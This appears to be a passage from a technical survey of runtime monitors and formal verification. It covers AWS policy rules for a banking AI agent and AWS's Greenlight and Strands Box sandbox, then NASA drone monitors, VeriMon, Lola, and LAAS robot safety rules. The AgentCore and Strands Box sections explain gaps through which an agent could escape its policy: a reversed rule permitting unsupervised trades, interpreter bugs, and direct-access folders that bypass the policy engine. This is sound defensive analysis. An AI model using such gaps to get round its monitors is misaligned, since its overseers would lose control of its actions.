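AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven requirements for an imaginary banking agent, each with a rule and a table of expected decisions. Several of the rules, as published in August 2026, do not match their descriptions. The clearest case is the requirement that the agent lose the power to trade after 15 minutes without contact with a human adviser. In outline, the rule is:

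permit trades *unless* an adviser has interacted within the last 15 minutes

The rule does not permit a trade three minutes after a conversation with the adviser but does permit one after 20 minutes, which is the opposite of what AWS's table lists. The rule's author presumably meant to write "when", or to forbid the trade rather than permit it.

The budget rule is supposed to stop the agent once its trades in a session exceed $60,000, but it adds up a field from the agent's price lookups and doesn't count the trades.

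The way the rules combine is also a problem. The bank wants every trade to meet five conditions: a known client, a recent price, a total within budget, an approval for large amounts and recent contact with an adviser. But each condition is in a separate permit rule, and one permit rule is enough to allow a request, so a trade with a recent price would go through whatever its total. To require all the conditions, the bank has to put them into a single permit rule or write them as forbid rules, as AWS's documentation does for its own budget example.

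The error is in the rule, not the engine, so a proof that the engine evaluates Dogwood correctly would not reveal it. The reversed rule would also pass the three checks in the earlier table, because it allows some trades but not others and conflicts with nothing. Running the two rows of AWS's table as tests would expose the error. People who write policies for agents should probably keep a list of example traces and expected decisions, and test against it whenever they change a rule.

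### Greenlight and the claim that agents cannot break a rule

AWS announced Greenlight, a service for drafting and checking rules for agents, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. The service is available as a preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards, business data and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts between the rules and looks for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Help Net Security reports that a team can see which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked before accepting the change. This helps teams avoid a monitor that is safe only because it refuses everything, since they can count how much legitimate work a rule would have stopped.

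At the conference, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that small error rates add up. By his figures, an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. (If mistakes are independent, the probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.) A monitor helps less than it may seem to, because stopping a mistake that violates a rule doesn't complete the task, and a mistake such as refunding $300 to the wrong customer may not violate any rule.

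Garman also claimed, according to ITWeb, that mathematical logic proves there is no "way an agent can break a specified rule". Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, was more careful. He told the Czech magazine Computertrends that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled. He also called Greenlight one tool among several and said that there is no miracle solution for AI safety. UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* similarly reports that he said the service covers all combinations of an agent's actions "within a specified model".

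The two statements are compatible if "specified" refers to the formal rule. The reversed banking rule counts as specified in this sense, and an agent that trades after 20 minutes without supervision does not break it. But most customers will care about the English sentence they started from. Garman's claim that there is no chance of misinterpretation is hard to accept when a language model translates that sentence into the rule. In Greenlight, people are asked to approve the rules, so their review is part of the trusted base.

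Bice gives the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A monitor that can only block tool calls cannot enforce this, because a passenger can be stranded when there is no call to block, such as when a storm cancels the flight or the agent does nothing. The airline could enforce a narrower rule, such as "do not cancel a booking before the passenger has a confirmed replacement", which is a safety property about actions the agent controls. Someone at the airline has to notice which cases the narrower rule leaves out and decide what to do about them.

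Greenlight deploys its rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that AWS released in 2026. Both can enforce Dogwood rules that depend on past events, so a cap on total refunds should be possible with Greenlight too. However, Help Net Security's account of the launch includes no example of such a rule.

Strands Box addresses a weakness of the gateway, which checks only the calls that pass through it. An agent running on a programmer's laptop can also use the shell, run Python code or connect directly to the internet. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that the sandbox uses the operating system to close these routes and sends everything through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. The checkpoints share one history, so a rule can block internet requests after the agent has read customer data,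 whether a shell command or a Python script read it. Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file has the same form.

This design has a larger trusted base. Marc Brooker, who wrote about it for AWS, acknowledges that the sandbox includes complex code such as interpreters, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS has tested this code extensively, but Brooker does not claim a proof. The user can also create a gap by accident if the configuration gives the agent direct access to a folder. The operating system controls that access, so the agent's reads and writes there never reach the policy engine. In such a folder, an agent could overwrite file 9 with an empty file even while a proven deletion rule was in force. AWS advises leaving any folder that needs a rule off the list of direct-access folders.

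## NASA drone monitors: proving the compiled code matches its specification

Cedar's developers check their engine by running it alongside a proven model on many inputs. A drone monitor can get a stronger guarantee because it is a small program that repeats the same short calculation at every time step. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a language whose compiler translates them into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the C code gives the same output as the specification on every possible input.

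### A thermostat written as streams

A Copilot specification consists of streams, which are endless sequences with one value per time step. Some streams come from sensors, and formulas define the others. A specification can also name triggers, which are functions that the monitor calls at every step where a given Boolean stream is true. The engineers who install the monitor write these functions, so they decide what happens after an alarm.

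The worked example in the paper is a thermostat. At step n, a sensor delivers a number b(n) from 0 to 255, which stands for a temperature between −50 and 100 °C. The specification converts it to Celsius and averages five values to smooth out noise:

- c(n) = b(n) × 150/255 − 50
- s = 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, c(0), c(1), c(2), …
- a(n) = (s(n) + s(n+1) + s(n+2) + s(n+3) + s(n+4)) / 5

The trigger "heaton" fires when a(n) is below 18, and "heatoff" fires when it is above 21. The five values of 19.5 stand in for readings that do not exist yet.

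The stream s never ends, but each average needs only five of its values. Copilot rejects any specification that refers to future inputs or needs an unlimited history, so the compiler can work out in advance how much memory a monitor will use. For the thermostat, it creates an array of five numbers and an index that marks the oldest one. This arrangement is a ring buffer, in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The application calls a C function named "step" once per time step, and the function does three things:

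1. It averages the buffer and calls "heaton" or "heatoff" if the average is too low or too high.
2. It converts the current sensor reading to Celsius and writes it over the oldest value.
3. It moves the index forward by one, returning to 0 after 4.

If the first two readings are 150 and 95, the monitor runs like this:

| Call | Reading | Average | Trigger | Buffer afterwards | Index afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
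| 1 | 150 (38.2 °C) | 19.5 | none | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 95 (5.9 °C) | 23.2 | heatoff | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 2 |

On the third call the average is 20.5, so neither trigger fires.

The hot reading arrives on the first call but switches the heating off only on the second. The specification causes this delay, because the last value in a(n) is s(n+4), which is the reading from step n−1. The C code reproduces the delay, and CopilotVerifier accepts the code. The delay hardly matters for a thermostat, but the proof would not reveal it to an engineer who wanted the newest reading in the average.

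### Proving one step

CopilotVerifier translates both the specification and the C code into SMT formulas. The specification translates almost directly. The C code is first compiled to LLVM's intermediate language by Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler. Crucible, a library from Galois, then runs the compiled code with symbols in place of numbers, which produces a formula for how one call of "step" changes the memory.

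The proof rests on a relation between the streams and the memory. For the thermostat, it holds at step n if

s(n+i) = buffer[(index + i) mod 5] for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

It holds at the start because all five stream values and all five buffer entries are 19.5.

Next, suppose it holds at some arbitrary step n, whatever the values in the buffer may be. After one call of "step", the time is n+1 and the index has moved forward by one, so the tool has to show that

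s(n+1+i) = new buffer[(index + 1 + i) mod 5] for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

where "index" is still the old index. For i from 0 to 3, these are entries that the call left alone, and they matched before. For i = 4, the position is (index + 5) mod 5, which is the old index. The call has just written c(n) there, and by definition s(n+5) is also c(n). The relation therefore survives the step.

For each of these equations, the solver looks for a buffer and a sensor reading that would make it false. It also checks that every array access stays within bounds. For the triggers, the tool replaces "heaton" and "heatoff" with stand-ins that record when the code calls them and with what argument. The solver then compares these records with the specification. The thermostat needs 5 small proofs for the start and 44 for the step, of which 30 are about array bounds.

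The solver only ever deals with a single step. Concluding that the two programs agree forever takes induction, which SMT solvers can't do, so the designers made that part of the argument themselves. CompCert's proof for register allocation uses the same kind of argument. But Leroy's proof covers every program, while CopilotVerifier has to run again for each new monitor, which makes it a form of translation validation.

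### Bugs in the compiler and monitors in flight

Scott and colleagues tried the tool on the examples in Copilot's test suite and found several bugs in the compiler, all of which Copilot's developers have since fixed. One bug made the function that gives the sign of a number return 1 for an input of 0, instead of 0 as specified. A monitor that used this function on a drone's vertical speed would have treated a hovering drone as a climbing one. Other bugs produced C code that read outside a buffer or did not compile. Copilot's developers already tested the compiler with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues argue that such tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

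The CopilotVerifier project took just under a year. The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, and its developers added 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. CompCert took far more work, but CopilotVerifier's developers could use Crucible and SMT solvers that already existed. Even so, the comparison suggests that a team with an ordinary budget can afford this kind of proof.

The largest published example is a monitor that warns when a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft. Let s be the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity. If both keep their course, they are closest after

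t = −(s · v) / (v · v)

seconds, at a distance of d = |s + t·v|. The horizontal condition is true if the aircraft are already within a distance D, or if d ≤ D and 0 ≤ t ≤ T for some time limit T. The monitor raises the alarm if this condition and a similar one for altitude are both true.

Suppose the other aircraft is 3,000 metres ahead and 400 metres to the side, approaching at 100 metres per second. Then t is 30 seconds and d is 400 metres, so limits of 35 seconds and 500 metres would make the horizontal condition true.

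CopilotVerifier proved in less than a second that the C code raises the alarm exactly when the specification requires it. It was fast because the solver does no floating-point arithmetic. It treats each operation, such as multiplication or a square root, as an unknown function and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. If the specification and the C code apply the same operations to the same inputs in the same order, their results must be equal, whatever those operations compute. The proof therefore does not show how large the rounding errors in t and d are, or whether the divisor can be zero.

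Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with monitors checked by CopilotVerifier. The monitors read status information from the drone's other software and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying the monitors, the team presented the proof along with random tests in which the monitors used limited time and memory and did not crash.

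### What the proof leaves to trust

CopilotVerifier's theorem covers the output of Clang at the lowest optimisation level, not the final machine code. At higher levels, Clang may replace a one-element array with a simple variable, which the tool does not recognise. Engineers can switch on optimisation when they build the version that flies, but they then have to trust Clang's optimiser, which is part of LLVM, where Alive2 found dozens of bugs. Compiling the C code with CompCert would remove the need to trust Clang's optimiser. Copilot's developers tried this but found that CompCert did not support many of their users' processors. CompCert has since added support for some, and the developers plan to try again.

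The trusted base also includes Crucible's model of LLVM and the translation of Copilot into formulas. To get the translation right, the developers have relied only on careful engineering and on comparing it with Copilot's interpreter. They also assume that the trigger functions don't write to the monitor's memory. If a faulty "heatoff" function overwrote the buffer, the proof would no longer apply.

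The treatment of floating-point numbers can also cause false alarms. If the specification leaves the division 150/255 to be done at run time, Clang still calculates it in advance and puts 0.588… into the code. The solver has no definition of division, so it cannot confirm that the two are equal. An optional mode gives basic arithmetic its standard meaning, but the tool then stops if it encounters a function such as sine.

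Users sometimes also have to state facts that CopilotVerifier assumes without proving. In one example in the paper, a stream alternates between 1 and 0, and the monitor uses it to pick an element from a two-element array. The index is always valid, but the proof of a step starts from an arbitrary buffer, which might contain 57, so the user has to state that the values are below 2. Users can make similar assumptions about sensors, for instance that a reading never reaches the largest 32-bit number, so that adding 1 cannot overflow. If such an assumption is false, the monitor may misbehave despite the proof, so these assumptions belong in the same review as the specification.

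### VeriMon: one proof for all formulas

Constant memory suits a thermostat but not a file store with an unlimited number of files. Rules for such systems need variables, as in "for every file x", and often time limits. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has both. MonPoly, a tool from ETH Zurich, checks logs against MFOTL formulas, and VeriMon is a version of it with a proof. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, wrote VeriMon's algorithm in the theorem prover Isabelle and proved it correct there. (This is Joshua Schneider, not Fred.)

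Suppose that whenever the agent deletes a file, some person must record the deletion one to two minutes later. As a formula, this is

delete(x) → ◊[1,2] ∃y. record(x, y)

where ◊[1,2] means "at some point between 1 and 2 minutes from now" and ∃y means "for some person y". The log contains these events:

- minute 1: the agent deletes files 7 and 9
- minute 2: Ana records the deletion of file 7
- minute 5: Ana records the deletion of file 9

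VeriMon reports one violation, with x = 9. It cannot report it before it reads the entry for minute 5, because until then a record from minute 3 could still arrive.

The theorem guarantees that every violation VeriMon reports is real, and that if the log so far makes a violation certain, VeriMon eventually reports it. These guarantees rule out monitors that always raise an alarm and monitors that never do.

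The proof covers every formula that VeriMon accepts, so nobody has to repeat it when a policy changes. However, VeriMon accepts only part of MFOTL. It stores the values that satisfy each part of a formula in finite tables, so it rejects a formula such as ¬delete(x) on its own, because infinitely many names satisfy it. It also rejects requirements about the future that have no time limit.

The definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines, and Isabelle generates 2,800 lines of executable OCaml from them. The parsers for the formula and the log come from MonPoly and are unverified, as are the 130 lines of code that connect them to the verified part. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in this kind of connecting code.

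In one test, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second, while MonPoly processed 23,000. VeriMon is slow for a large company's logs but probably fast enough for a single AI agent's tool calls.

VeriMon can also be used to check faster monitors. Schneider and colleagues generated random formulas and logs and compared VeriMon's output with that of MonPoly and DejaVu, neither of which has a correctness proof. They found two errors in MonPoly. One made it report an extra violation after the end of the log. The other, in a heavily optimised part of the code, gave wrong results for certain formulas that combine "and not" with "since". DejaVu differed from the standard meaning of formulas in three ways, all involving equations such as x = 24. These differences were less serious, and DejaVu's developers had already documented the reason for one of them.

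VeriMon plays the same role here as the Lean model does for Cedar, although a disagreement could also come from the small unverified part of VeriMon. A year later, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues from the same group extended VeriMon in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic Extended Report*. The new version is faster and can compute averages and sums, including the sum needed for a rule that limits the total amount an agent refunds. Comparing it with MonPoly exposed more previously unknown bugs.

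### Lola monitors in Rust

Lola is a stream language much like Copilot, but its formulas can also refer to future values, in which case the monitor delays its verdict until those values arrive. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler that translates Lola into Rust and adds the outline of a correctness proof to the code as annotations. A separate program, Viper, then checks this proof with an SMT solver. If the check succeeds, the monitor computes what the specification requires on inputs of any length and never crashes, provided it has enough memory.

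The annotations have to connect a specification that refers to infinite streams with a program that keeps only a few recent values. The compiler does this with "ghost memory", a second store that keeps every value the monitor has ever received or computed. The annotations state that the newest entries in the ghost memory always equal the contents of the real memory, a relation similar to the one in CopilotVerifier's proof. The ghost memory doesn't affect what the monitor computes, so the compiler can delete it after the proof.

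The checks were much slower than CopilotVerifier's. Checking a monitor that warns when a drone flies too low or too high took a median of 225 seconds over 20 runs. Checking one for a server's network traffic took about 15 minutes, and almost 90 in the worst case. The checks were slower partly because Viper models what arithmetic operations do instead of treating them as unknown functions. This also exposed a possible error in a third monitor, which detects the phases of a drone's flight. Viper could not complete the proof because the specification divided by a sensor value that might be zero.

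Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote this specification without the division, but only four runs succeeded. Two had not finished after three hours, and in four others Viper crashed or reported that an annotation might be false. The monitor was the same each time, so the failures came from the solver's search. A team rechecking its monitor automatically after every change would find such results hard to use.

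Requiring constant memory also limits what engineers can specify. Schwenger (2020) explains in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* that RTLola, the real-time version of Lola, cannot exactly express the rule that a barometer must deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second. It can count the readings once per second, but that misses some violations. Suppose 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings arrive in four successive half-seconds. Both one-second counts are 10, but 14 readings arrive during the middle two half-seconds. A monitor that checked every possible one-second interval would have to store the time of each recent reading, and the number of readings can't be known in advance.

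### Evidence for certification

In aviation, a proof is useful only if the people who certify the aircraft accept it. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, gives official guidance on using formal methods as evidence. Scott and colleagues write that there are still few examples of its successful use on safety-critical systems.

SMT queries are nearly unreadable for human auditors, so CopilotVerifier can print each of its small proofs with an explanation in words, such as "this stream value equals that buffer entry". Engineers can arrange these explanations in a tree, with the claim that the C code matches the specification at the top and the solver's results at the bottom. The tree can also list assumptions, such as those about Clang and the trigger functions. Scott and colleagues plan to develop the format with auditors and do not yet claim that any regulator has accepted it.

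Even an accepted proof shows only that the code follows the specification, which engineers call verification. Checking whether the specification itself is right is called validation, and CopilotVerifier, VeriMon and the Lola compiler do not do this.

### Errors in the specifications

Engineers usually validate a specification by running it on recorded flights in which someone has marked where the monitor should raise an alarm. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had specifications that had passed tests on logs and simulations, and the people who wrote them believed they were correct. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, adds assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the outputs to these specifications. An SMT solver then looks for a sequence of inputs that satisfies the assumptions but violates an assertion.

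The solver exposed problems in 5 of the 10 specifications. One was in a fuel monitor that should report when the tank is half empty, below 25% and below 10%. It calculated the fuel level as

(fuel at start − fuel now) / fuel at start

which is the share already used, not the share left. With a full tank the result is 0, so the monitor would report all three levels at take-off. With an almost empty tank the result is close to 1, and the monitor would report nothing. The assertion that exposed the error said only that once the fuel has fallen below a level, it stays below it. Its author did not have to repeat the calculation or suspect that it was wrong.

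Another specification was supposed to detect a frozen sensor by checking whether its last six readings were all equal. At the start of a flight there are no earlier readings, so the monitor used 0 in their place. If the first real reading was also 0, the monitor immediately reported the sensor as frozen. This case is unlikely, which is probably why the tests missed it. A third specification chose the more trustworthy of two sensors, but the monitor could select both if they scored exactly 50% each.

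Such errors matter more when the monitor can take control. Dauer and colleagues had in mind ASTM F3269, an aviation standard then in preparation, which uses a design much like Simplex. Their example has a separate fallback for each phase of flight. The drone brakes during take-off, opens a parachute if it leaves its permitted area in flight, or climbs again after a bad landing approach. The solver proved that the monitor never orders two of these fallbacks at once, which addresses Goodloe's worry about conflicting responses.

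That proof assumes that the drone never leaves its permitted area while landing. The assumption comes from the operating plan, and a strong gust of wind could make it false. The monitor might then order the drone to open its parachute and climb at the same time. Writing the assumption into the specification at least lets a reviewer see it, and the drone's engineers could add a second monitor that checks it in flight.

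Assertions reveal a mistake only if it conflicts with something else people have written down. The fuel monitor's author could write a useful assertion just from knowing that fuel does not come back during a flight. For the rule "no deletion without an approval", a useful assertion might be that each approval permits at most one deletion. With it, the solver would expose the problem with files that somebody recreates under an old name.

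## Mobile robots: safety rules found by a model checker

In the cases so far, people wrote a monitor's rules, and tools then checked the rules or the code that implements them. A model checker can also search for the rules, given a description of the danger and of the actions the monitor can take against it. A group at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed such a method for robots that work near people. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which the group later named SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework).

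The monitor has its own sensors and ways to intervene, separate from the robot's main controller. The method assumes nothing about that controller, so the model contains everything the robot could physically do, and the monitor can only remove possibilities from it.

### From a hazard to a set of states

The first step is a hazard analysis. Engineers draw diagrams of the robot's missions and combine every message and condition in them with guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than". Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, gives an example from a robot that measures the lights along airport runways. The words "other than", applied to "the operator loads the map", mean that the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot might then drive into a prohibited area. For each hazard that a monitor could prevent, the engineers write an invariant. They treat any violation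 of it as immediate and irreversible damage, so the monitor has to intervene before a violation occurs.

Machin and colleagues work through a factory robot with an arm on a mobile base. The robot avoids collisions by measuring the distance from its base to obstacles, so an arm that sticks out could hit somebody while the robot drives. The invariant, for a speed limit V, is

arm folded ∨ speed < V

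Next, the engineers cut each observed variable into ranges. The limit splits the speed into two ranges, and a safety margin m splits the lower one again. With a limit of 1 metre per second and a margin of 0.2, for example, the ranges would be below 0.8, from 0.8 to 1, and 1 or more. The arm has only two positions, so it has no margin. Three speed ranges and two arm positions give six states:

| Speed | Arm | Kind of state | Rule found |
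|---|---|---|---|
| low | folded | safe | none |
| low | extended | safe | none |
| in the margin | folded | warning | block the arm |
| in the margin | extended | warning | brake |
| too high | folded | warning | block the arm |
| too high | extended | catastrophic | – |

In one step, the speed can stay in its range or move to a neighbouring one, and the arm can change position at the same time. A warning state is one step away from the catastrophic state. "In the margin, folded" is a warning state because the robot might speed up and extend its arm in the same step.

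Finally, the engineers describe the interventions by their effects. Braking lowers the speed by one range. Blocking the arm keeps it folded, but works only if the arm is already folded.

### How the model checker finds the rules

Engineers can build the rules one at a time, using NuSMV, an open-source model checker, to search for paths to the catastrophic state. The first path it finds goes through "in the margin, extended", where the arm cannot be blocked and only braking helps. With a braking rule added for that state, NuSMV finds a second path, through "in the margin, folded", and then a third, through "too high, folded". In both states, either intervention would prevent the step into catastrophe. Machin and colleagues choose to block the arm, which lets the robot keep its speed. With these rules added, NuSMV finds no more paths.

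A real robot takes time to slow down, so in Masson's version of the model, the monitor can rely on the brakes only if the speed has just entered the margin. A robot that has been there for longer may already be just below the limit. The rules in the table also work under this condition. They keep the arm folded in both of the other warning states, so the robot can enter "in the margin, extended" only from the low speed range. The monitor therefore always starts to brake at the bottom of the margin.

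The margin must be large enough for the brakes to work in time. Engineers can't use the model to find out how large that is, because its steps have no fixed length. They have to calculate the margin separately, using the robot's continuous motion and the monitor's reaction time.

### Permissiveness

A monitor that always brakes also keeps the robot out of the catastrophic state. To exclude such monitors, the method has a second requirement, permissiveness, which means that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. Both requirements are formulas in computation tree logic (CTL). While LTL describes single runs, CTL describes the tree of all possible continuations. A means "on every continuation" and E "on at least one", and they combine with the familiar G ("always") and F ("at some point"):

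- safety: AG ¬catastrophic
- permissiveness: AG EF s, for every state s that is not catastrophic

The second formula requires that, whatever has happened so far, the robot can still get to s. If the monitor always brakes, the robot never leaves the low speed range, so the formula fails for the three warning states. A monitor that brakes only in the three warning states also fails, because it stops the robot from ever exceeding the limit, even when its arm is folded and speed is harmless.

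No single run can show that a monitor lacks permissiveness, since a robot that never drives fast may have had no reason to. Permissiveness must therefore be established before the robot runs, and model checking is well suited to this. The TLA+ check that the file store's monitor can reach a state with allowed = 1 tested a weaker form of this requirement, EF without the AG. The difference matters for a monitor that locks the store permanently after the first refused deletion. Approved deletions are possible at the start, so EF holds, but they are impossible after the lock, so AG EF does not.

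The method also has a stricter form of permissiveness, which requires that the robot can stay in a state indefinitely. The rules in the table violate it for "in the margin, extended", where the monitor brakes at once. Machin and colleagues accept this violation. Their automatic search found three sets of rules that satisfy AG EF, and the set in the table has the fewest states in which the robot cannot stay. The other two also require braking at high speed with the arm folded, since that is the only remaining choice that leaves every state reachable.

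If the engineers forget a physical constraint, the model contains steps that the real robot can never take. Rules that are safe despite these extra steps are also safe without them. But the search may count a state as reachable only because of such a step, so rules that are permissive in the model may not be permissive on the real robot. For the same reason, when Machin and colleagues check permissiveness, they ignore paths on which two independent variables change at the same instant, but they include these paths when they check safety.

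### Invariants with no solution

The factory robot came from the German company Kuka. Its hazard analysis produced 100 deviations of non-zero severity and 13 invariants, 7 of which a monitor could handle, according to Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*. For the airport robot, built by the French company Sterela, engineers examined 1,623 possible deviations and identified 10 hazards, 4 of which the monitor could address. Most of the others called for operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm that a runway is closed.

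Machin and colleagues and Masson describe seven of these invariants in detail:

| Robot | Invariant | First search | What the engineers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka | no extended arm at high speed | no solution with brakes alone | let the monitor block the arm |
| Kuka | no tilting of a box held in the gripper | no solution | let the monitor lock the gripper, or dropped the rule in the storage area |
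| Kuka | lower speed limit with a box on the base | no solution | added the gripper to the model |
| Sterela | speed limit | solved | – |
| Sterela | no movement without radio contact | solved | – |
| Sterela | no entry into prohibited areas | no solution | accepted a weaker form of permissiveness |
| Sterela | no collisions | no solution | added a sensor and a steering restriction |

Five of the seven had no solution at first. Masson was looking for cases in which the search fails, so this failure rate is not typical, and the reasons for the failures are more informative than their number.

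Some searches failed because the monitor lacked a necessary intervention. It could stop the Kuka arm from tilting but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when the arm was already tilted. Once the monitor could also lock the gripper, the search found exactly one set of rules. The engineers' alternative was to allow tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short way. This weakens the safety requirement, and Masson considers it undesirable.

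For prohibited areas, the only intervention is a full stop, which the monitor triggers when the robot gets too close. The stopped robot is still too close, so the monitor never lets it move again, and in practice someone has to go and move it. States far from the boundary are no longer reachable, so AG EF fails. The engineers settled for EF, which only requires that the robot can reach each state from its starting point.

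Braking was again the only intervention for the box on the base. In the first model a box could appear at any moment, so the monitor had to keep the robot slow even when it carried nothing. Machin and colleagues then added the assumption that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the base. The monitor can observe the gripper, so it can detect when a box may be about to arrive. The search now found 32 sets of rules, but Machin and colleagues point out that none of them covers a worker who puts a box on a fast-moving robot by hand. The safety guarantee now depends on this assumption, as well as on perfect sensors and a fault-free monitor.

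Engineers can also learn from a failed search what a robot lacks while they can still change its design. The Sterela robot carries its light sensor on a support that extends to the right, passing 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. Its original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a person's legs, so a safe monitor would have kept the robot away from both. The engineers added a scanner on the support to tell low obstacles from high ones. Even then, a full stop near every lamp would have made measurements impossible, because the robot has to work in a warning state, close to an object it must not hit. The solution was a new intervention that prevents the robot from steering further towards the lamps but lets it keep driving. Finding one that was both safe and practical to build took several rounds of discussion with Sterela.

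### When the search is too large

With two interventions, the monitor has four options in each warning state: use neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Three warning states therefore give 4³ = 64 candidate sets of rules. The search tool arranges the candidates as a tree, with one level per warning state, and uses NuSMV to discard whole branches that cannot lead to a solution.

Masson first modelled the collision invariant with a single obstacle that occupies one point. This model had 16 warning states and about 4 billion candidates before pruning, and the tool found one solution. Real obstacles may be long walls, and there may be several at once, so a more realistic model divides the robot and its surroundings into five zones, any number of which may be occupied. It had 94 warning states and about 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidates. The thorough search didn't finish in a reasonable time. A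 faster version, which may miss solutions, stopped after 4 minutes without finding any.

Masson then wrote the rules by hand, using the solution to the simple model as a guide. The monitor stops the robot if a high obstacle, or one of unknown height, enters any zone. The monitor restricts steering to the right if a low obstacle is near the sensor support. NuSMV confirmed that these rules are safe and permissive. Checking one candidate set of rules is much easier than searching through all of them, so engineers with a good guess can use the method on models too large for the search.

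People also have to read the rules. For the simple collision model, the tool printed 16 numbered states and listed the states in which each intervention applies. Masson had to condense this output by hand into two short conditions. Anyone reviewing a monitor's rules would want the condensed version, which NuSMV can also check.

The tool handles each invariant separately, so the rules for different invariants might conflict, for example by requiring the robot to brake and accelerate at once. Engineers therefore combine the models at the end and check safety and permissiveness again. They also have to list any forbidden combinations of interventions that the models don't capture. The four Sterela invariants produced no conflicts.

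Later work mostly addresses cases where the search finds no rules. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* names the generic form of permissiveness as a frequent cause, since it requires every harmless state to remain reachable. Engineers can now list the functions the robot needs. If the Kuka robot never has to exceed the speed limit, for instance, brakes alone are enough. Other additions identify which states a set of rules makes unreachable and suggest new interventions. The group has also applied the method to a third robot, which feeds livestock. In July 2026, LAAS-CNRS's *Critical autonomous systems* still listed SMOF among the group's work on runtime monitoring, alongside newer tools that run formal models of a robot's software directly.

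### Drona: monitoring the assumptions behind a check

The Toulouse method assumes that the brakes work and that the margin is large enough. Engineers can also monitor such assumptions while the robot operates. In *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) do this with Drona, a framework for drones.

Their example is a drone that patrols a list of places in a city. Its high-level software plans routes and handles events such as a low battery. It moves in discrete steps, so a model checker can explore it. Below it are the flight controllers, which turn "go to this point" into continuous changes of thrust. Desai and colleagues treat them as a black box and make one assumption about them: on the way to a point, the drone stays within a distance ε of the straight line. The line then lies inside a tube of radius ε, and the planner has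 to choose routes whose tubes touch no obstacle. The argument for safety has two parts:

(no tube touches an obstacle) ∧ (the drone stays in the tubes) ⟹ no collision

Model checking deals with the first part, and a runtime monitor watches the second.

The high-level software has about 3,500 lines in P, which AWS also uses. The model checker runs the actual code under many different orders of events, but not necessarily all of them, so Desai and colleagues also call this "systematic testing". Part of the route planner is external code, which the model checker simply executes. The planner chooses routes by sampling, so each execution shows only one of the routes it might return, which is much weaker evidence than a proof about the planner.

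Within minutes, the model checker found that the drone could take off with a low battery. Simulations had missed this because the simulator always starts with a full battery. Several hours of simulated flights afterwards exposed new bugs only at the interface between P and external C code.

Desai and colleagues write the assumption about the controllers in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously. For one leg of a flight, the formula is

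(within ε of the line) U[0,t] (within ε of the target)

It requires the drone to stay in the tube until it gets close to the target, which must happen within time t. The deadline makes this a safety property.

Signal temporal logic also measures how far a run is from violating the formula, a number called robustness. If the tube has a radius of 1.7 metres and the drone is 1.6 metres from the line, the robustness is at most 0.1. A negative value means a violation. A monitor can therefore warn when the value gets small, whereas the deletion monitor cannot report that an agent has almost deleted a file.

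Choosing ε involves a trade-off, because wide tubes make the planner reject routes that the drone could fly safely, while the drone leaves narrow tubes more often. Desai and colleagues used more than 1,000 simulated flights to fit formulas that calculate ε and t from the length and direction of a leg. For a level flight of 10 metres, their formula gives an ε of about 1.7 metres.

They then simulated 50 flights around a tilted figure of eight, using the drone's real control software, and two violated the assumption. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted values are tight but not guaranteed, and give this as their reason for monitoring. In another simulation, the monitor reported that the drone had strayed from its planned route on two stretches. In a third, it directly checked whether the drone stayed at least half a metre from every obstacle for 120 seconds, and detected a violation.

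These results show that the monitor can detect a false assumption, but not that the drone can recover in time, because the simulations did not test a fallback. By the time the half-metre monitor reported a violation, the drone was already too close. Desai and colleagues suggest acting earlier, when the robustness starts to fall.

The same approach works for assumptions about the surroundings. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, used a model checker for a delivery robot that must never be moving when it collides with something. The robot brakes when the distance to an approaching obstacle falls to

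braking distance + (assumed top speed of the obstacle × braking time) + buffer

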